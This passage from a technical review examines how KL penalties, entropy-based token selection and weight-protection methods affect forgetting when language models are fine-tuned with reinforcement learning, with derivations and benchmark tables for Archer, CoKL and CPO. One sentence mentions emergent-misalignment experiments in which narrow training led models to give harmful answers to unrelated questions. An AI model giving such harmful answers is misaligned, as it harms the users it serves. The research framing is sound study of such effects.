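In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to larger models. They found that high-entropy tokens in mathematical solutions are mostly connecting words and decision points, while low-entropy tokens are mostly facts or parts that complete words. Their method, Archer, sets β to zero for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response and lets their probabilities change by up to 50% before clipping takes effect. The other tokens have a β of 0.001 and a clipping limit of 20%. Archer sets the entropy threshold separately for each response because a single threshold for the whole batch could label as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response as decision points.

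The team varied the penalty on the low-entropy tokens while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to write programs. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, the model scored 26.6% with no penalty, 29.4% at β = 0.001 and 26.2% at β = 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself. The model scored 26.0% when trained with ordinary GRPO, also without a penalty.

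These results suggest that a small penalty on most tokens helps, but they don't show whether sparing the uncertain tokens also helps, because the ablation has no run with β at 0.001 on every token. Archer's wider clipping also contributed. When the limit for high-entropy tokens was 20% instead of 50%, the score was 27.7%.

Other methods select tokens by the covariance between log-probability and advantage. A token scores highly if it was already probable and the update would make it more probable, which lowers entropy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes one such method, KL-Cov, and applies its penalty to only 0.02% of tokens, with a coefficient of 1. Like PPO's clipping, this penalty compares the policy with the one that wrote the batch, not with a frozen reference. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), KL-Cov averaged 44.4%, and GRPO with a raised upper clipping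 limit averaged 44.7%. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) constrains low-entropy tokens according to their covariance.

### Separating accuracy from the choice among correct answers

The penalty can also be limited by using a checker that marks whole responses as right or wrong. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), which splits the KL divergence into parts and keeps only one of them.

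Let q be the probability that the reference model answers a prompt correctly, and z the probability that the policy does. Write π_ref⁺ and π⁺ for the two models' distributions over correct responses alone, rescaled to add up to 1, and π_ref⁻ and π⁻ for the same over wrong responses. For a correct response y, π_ref(y) = q · π_ref⁺(y) and π(y) = z · π⁺(y), so the log-ratio splits in two:

log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] = log(q/z) + log[π_ref⁺(y)/π⁺(y)]

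Wrong responses split in the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − z in place of q and z. Averaging over everything the reference model writes gives

KL(π_ref || π) = q log(q/z) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − z)] + q · KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π_ref⁻ || π⁻)

The two logarithmic terms measure the change in accuracy. The third measures the change in the relative probabilities of correct responses, and the last does so for wrong ones. CoKL penalises only KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺).

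In the earlier three-response example, the reference model gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.70 and the right answers B and C probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05. The table compares two policies that are both right 96% of the time.

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL from the change in accuracy | Full forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps B and C at 5 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 |
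| Almost abandons C | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 0.32 |

For the policy that almost abandons C, about 95% of the full divergence comes from being right more often. The ordinary penalty is nearly the same for both policies, whereas CoKL penalises only the one that almost abandons C, a correct method.

The paper proves that when the objective is accuracy minus β times the CoKL penalty, shifting probability from wrong to right answers without changing the relative probabilities of the right ones raises the objective by exactly the gain in accuracy. The exact optimum at every positive β is therefore the filtered model described earlier.

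The other theorem covers the full penalty, whose optimum also keeps the balance among correct responses but leaves some probability on wrong ones. For reverse KL, Dymetman's formula from earlier gives the accuracy. For forward KL it is

z = [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

In the example with β = 0.25, the optimal policy answers correctly 84% of the time with forward KL, 96% with reverse KL and 100% with CoKL. At the optimum, CoKL therefore improves accuracy but not variety, and the improvement is negligible at the small values of β that are now common.

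CoKL may still help before training reaches the optimum. In a simulation, a small network learned to choose among 200 actions, 12 of which were correct for each kind of problem. Among runs with a final accuracy near 96%, the CoKL run kept more of the correct actions in use than the runs with entropy, forward-KL or reverse-KL regularisation. The exact optima under forward and reverse KL have the same balance among correct actions as under CoKL, so its advantage over those two must come from the path of training.

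### Training with a buffer of correct answers

The gradient of the CoKL penalty compares two averages:

∇CoKL = −E₁[∇ log π(y)] + E₂[∇ log π(y)]

Here E₁ averages over the reference model's correct responses and E₂ over the policy's own. Training raises the probability of correct answers that the reference model would give and lowers the probability of correct answers that the policy gives too often. For the policy that almost never gives C, the gradient is 0.16 on B's logit, −0.16 on C's and zero on A's, so a descent step raises C's logit and lowers B's.

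The team tested the method on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then on open-ended chat with a learned reward model, and measured how much mathematics it retained. In the chat stage, CoKL worked as follows:

1. Freeze the maths-trained model as the reference. Have it write eight answers to each of 512 prompts from the maths training set, and discard any prompt with no correct answer. Store the rest in a buffer.
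2. At each step, compute the GRPO loss on 64 chat prompts and draw eight maths prompts from the buffer.
3. Have the current policy write eight new answers to each maths prompt, and check them.
4. Add β times the CoKL loss, with β at 1. This loss lowers the average log-probability of the policy's new correct answers and raises that of the stored ones.
5. If none of the new answers to a prompt is correct, use only the stored ones.

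Once the buffer is full, training no longer needs the reference model, because the loss uses only the stored text. The runs used for comparison applied forward or reverse KL to maths prompts from the same buffer. No run penalised divergence on the chat prompts. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three maths test sets and the reward model's score for chat.

| Method in the chat stage | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
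|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat stage | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, maths prompts | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL, maths prompts | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CoKL, maths prompts | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting here, unlike in most of the experiments in the previous section. The smallest model lost more than 90% of its maths accuracy. An ordinary forward KL on old prompts prevented much of the loss at every size. Retention with CoKL differed by at most 0.6 points, but CoKL allowed more progress in chat, especially in the smallest model. Applying the penalty to maths prompts therefore mattered more than restricting it to correct responses.

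The 4-billion-parameter model did far worse at mathematics with reverse KL than with no penalty, which suggests that the update was unstable, not just weakly restrained. The reverse KL coefficient of 0.001 was the best of three values tried on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a different value might have suited the larger one.

It isn't clear why CoKL preserved accuracy in this test. Its theorems assume that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but the chat stage had no reward for mathematics. In its exact form, CoKL would not penalise a policy that answered only 1% of the maths prompts correctly, as long as the relative probabilities of those correct answers stayed the same. Step 5 pushes the policy somewhat toward accuracy by training it on correct solutions whenever all its own attempts fail, which happened for 16% of the maths prompts with the smallest model but only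 3% with the largest. When the team added an explicit loss for falling below the reference model's accuracy, retention didn't improve consistently and chat scores fell at every size.

### Five visual tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies underestimated how much reinforcement learning causes models to forget. Some of these studies used datasets released two to seven years before the model. Pretraining may therefore have included similar material, making the tasks easy to retain. Luo's team used five image-based tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025. They trained Qwen3-VL models on medical images, maze navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts, in that order.

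They also derived a bound on how much performance a policy can lose on an earlier task:

change in expected reward ≤ B · √(H · K / 2)

B is the range of the reward and H is the maximum response length in tokens. K is the average token KL from the old policy to the new one, measured on the earlier task's prompts and over text that the old policy writes. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected reward can't change by more than B times the total variation distance between the old and new response distributions.
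2. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the sequence KL.
3. By the chain rule, the sequence KL equals H · K.

For a reward between 0 and 1, a sequence KL of 0.02 nats on the old prompts allows accuracy to fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more the bound guarantees nothing, and long responses often reach tens of nats. Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, so reverse KL on the old prompts would give an equally valid bound. The bound's value is in showing that KL should be measured on the old prompts. KL on the new task's prompts gives no such bound, because a policy could match the old one exactly on every maze and still answer medical questions differently.

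The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five tasks. The penalised GRPO runs used a β of 0.04 on the current task's prompts. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies the importance ratio to whole responses, and Luo and colleagues built CPO on it.

| Model and method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO without penalty | 55.90 | 44.29 |
| 2B, GRPO with penalty | 48.82 | 42.32 |
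| 2B, GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 |
| 2B, CPO | 65.34 | 53.82 |
| 4B, GRPO without penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 |
| 4B, GRPO with penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 |
| 8B, GRPO without penalty | 66.06 | 56.56 |
| 8B, GSPO | 69.36 | 55.56 |
| 8B, CPO | 69.23 | 67.48 |

The penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points at 4 billion parameters and lowered it by 2.0 at 2 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter results include no penalised run. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. The results can be read slightly more favourably, because the penalised runs lost 6.5 points at both sizes between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, against 10.9 and 11.6 without the penalty. But the smaller penalised model had also learned much less, so it had less accuracy to lose.

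Navigation accounts for most of the difference between the two sizes. An answer to a maze counts only if every step is right, so scores on this task vary widely. At the end of the sequence, the penalised 4-billion-parameter model solved 32.7% of the mazes and the unpenalised one 15.3%. At 2 billion parameters, the penalised model solved 4.4% and the unpenalised one 17.1%. On the other four tasks, the penalised models scored higher by an average of 0.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.7 at 2 billion.

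Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on changes to the weights, so it needs no data from earlier tasks. Near the old weights, the KL on old prompts is roughly quadratic in the change to the weights, and its curvature shows which weights matter most. Estimating that curvature would require the old data, so CPO instead assumes that the weights that moved furthest while the model learned a task matter for that task. After each task, it marks the 2.5% of weights in each matrix that moved most (10% for the smallest model). During later tasks, it penalises the absolute movement of every weight marked so far.

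The fair baseline for CPO is GSPO, which ended 3.8 points above penalised GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model. CPO scored 11.4 points above GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.15%, hardly better than GSPO, so the choice of weights matters. The theory only partly explains the result, because it leads to a penalty on squared movement, and that version reached just 57.36%. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty lets many protected weights move a little, and that these small changes add up. CPO also kept the KL on earlier tasks' prompts much lower than GSPO did, as their bound suggests.

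### When divergence on the new task is a useful warning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting, which seems to conflict with these results. Luo and colleagues describe that paper as partly crediting GRPO's KL penalty for low forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without one. Their finding is a correlation across runs in which nothing constrained KL on the new task. KL on the new task can therefore predict forgetting in such runs and still be a poor quantity to penalise.

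The KL on new prompts can perfectly predict the KL on old prompts across unpenalised runs, yet penalising the first may barely reduce the second. Suppose a model has two weights, at distances u and v from their starting points, and the KL is (u² + 0.01v²)/2 on new prompts and (0.01u² + v²)/2 on old prompts. If every unpenalised run moves both weights by the same distance, and only that distance varies between runs, the two KLs are always equal. A strong penalty on the new prompts then holds u near zero but leaves v almost free, so the KL falls by about 99% on new prompts but only about 1% on old prompts.

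Penalising the new-task KL should work better when the same weights matter for both tasks, as is likely when old and new prompts are similar. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studied such a case, in which a model writes paths between pairs of points in a graph. After supervised training, the model was trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of familiar and new pairs from the same graph. The paper measured forgetting on the familiar pairs left out of reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the model kept losing earlier knowledge during training. Stronger penalties made it harder to learn the new pairs.

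A penalty can affect a model's behavior even on prompts unlike those it is applied to. In the emergent-misalignment experiments, a penalty on narrow training examples sharply reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions. A developer can't tell in advance whether this will happen, but can check by scoring a sample of old prompts during training.

### Distillation on prompts from outside the task

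If forgetting comes from drift on old prompts, developers can penalise drift on those prompts directly. They collect prompts that cover the behaviour they want to keep, have the reference model answer them, and add a distillation loss on those answers to every reinforcement-learning update. The policy can then change freely on the new task's prompts.

The forward-KL runs in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* come close to testing this remedy. At 1.7 billion parameters, distillation on old maths prompts prevented most of the loss in mathematics, and the chat score fell by less than one point. However, the prompts came from the training set for the ability being measured, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred general prompts would protect abilities that none of them exercise. The experiment also had no run with the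 usual penalty on the chat prompts, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of prompts.

The full KL can be applied more broadly than CoKL because it needs no checker. Most requests to a chat model have no answer that a program can mark as right or wrong. For these, the paper suggests setting a threshold on a continuous score, but that would bring back the errors of a learned reward model.

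The extra prompts also slow training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the first step took 205 seconds with plain GRPO, 310 with forward KL on maths prompts and 323 with CoKL, partly because maths answers are much longer than chat answers. With a small buffer, the policy could also memorise the stored answers instead of learning the wider ability behind them. The forward-KL run used 16 prompts per step for 600 steps, so it returned to each of its 512 prompts about 19 times.

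Related work on supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion but doesn't fill the gap. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on questions from five domains, such as law and business. They added on-policy distillation from the original model, which was given a reference answer when scoring the fine-tuned model's text. Scores were 18.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on a general question-answering test and 10.2% higher on instruction following, which recovered part of what fine-tuning had lost. But the distillation used the same domain questions, and the team had also rewritten the training answers in a style closer to the model's own.

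A more decisive experiment would train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning twice, once with the distillation loss on general chat prompts and once with the usual penalty on the maths prompts. If both runs reached the same maths score, their results on programming, safety and instruction following would show which set of prompts better preserves these abilities. The maths training would have to cause substantial forgetting without any penalty, as the chat stage did here, for the comparison to be useful.
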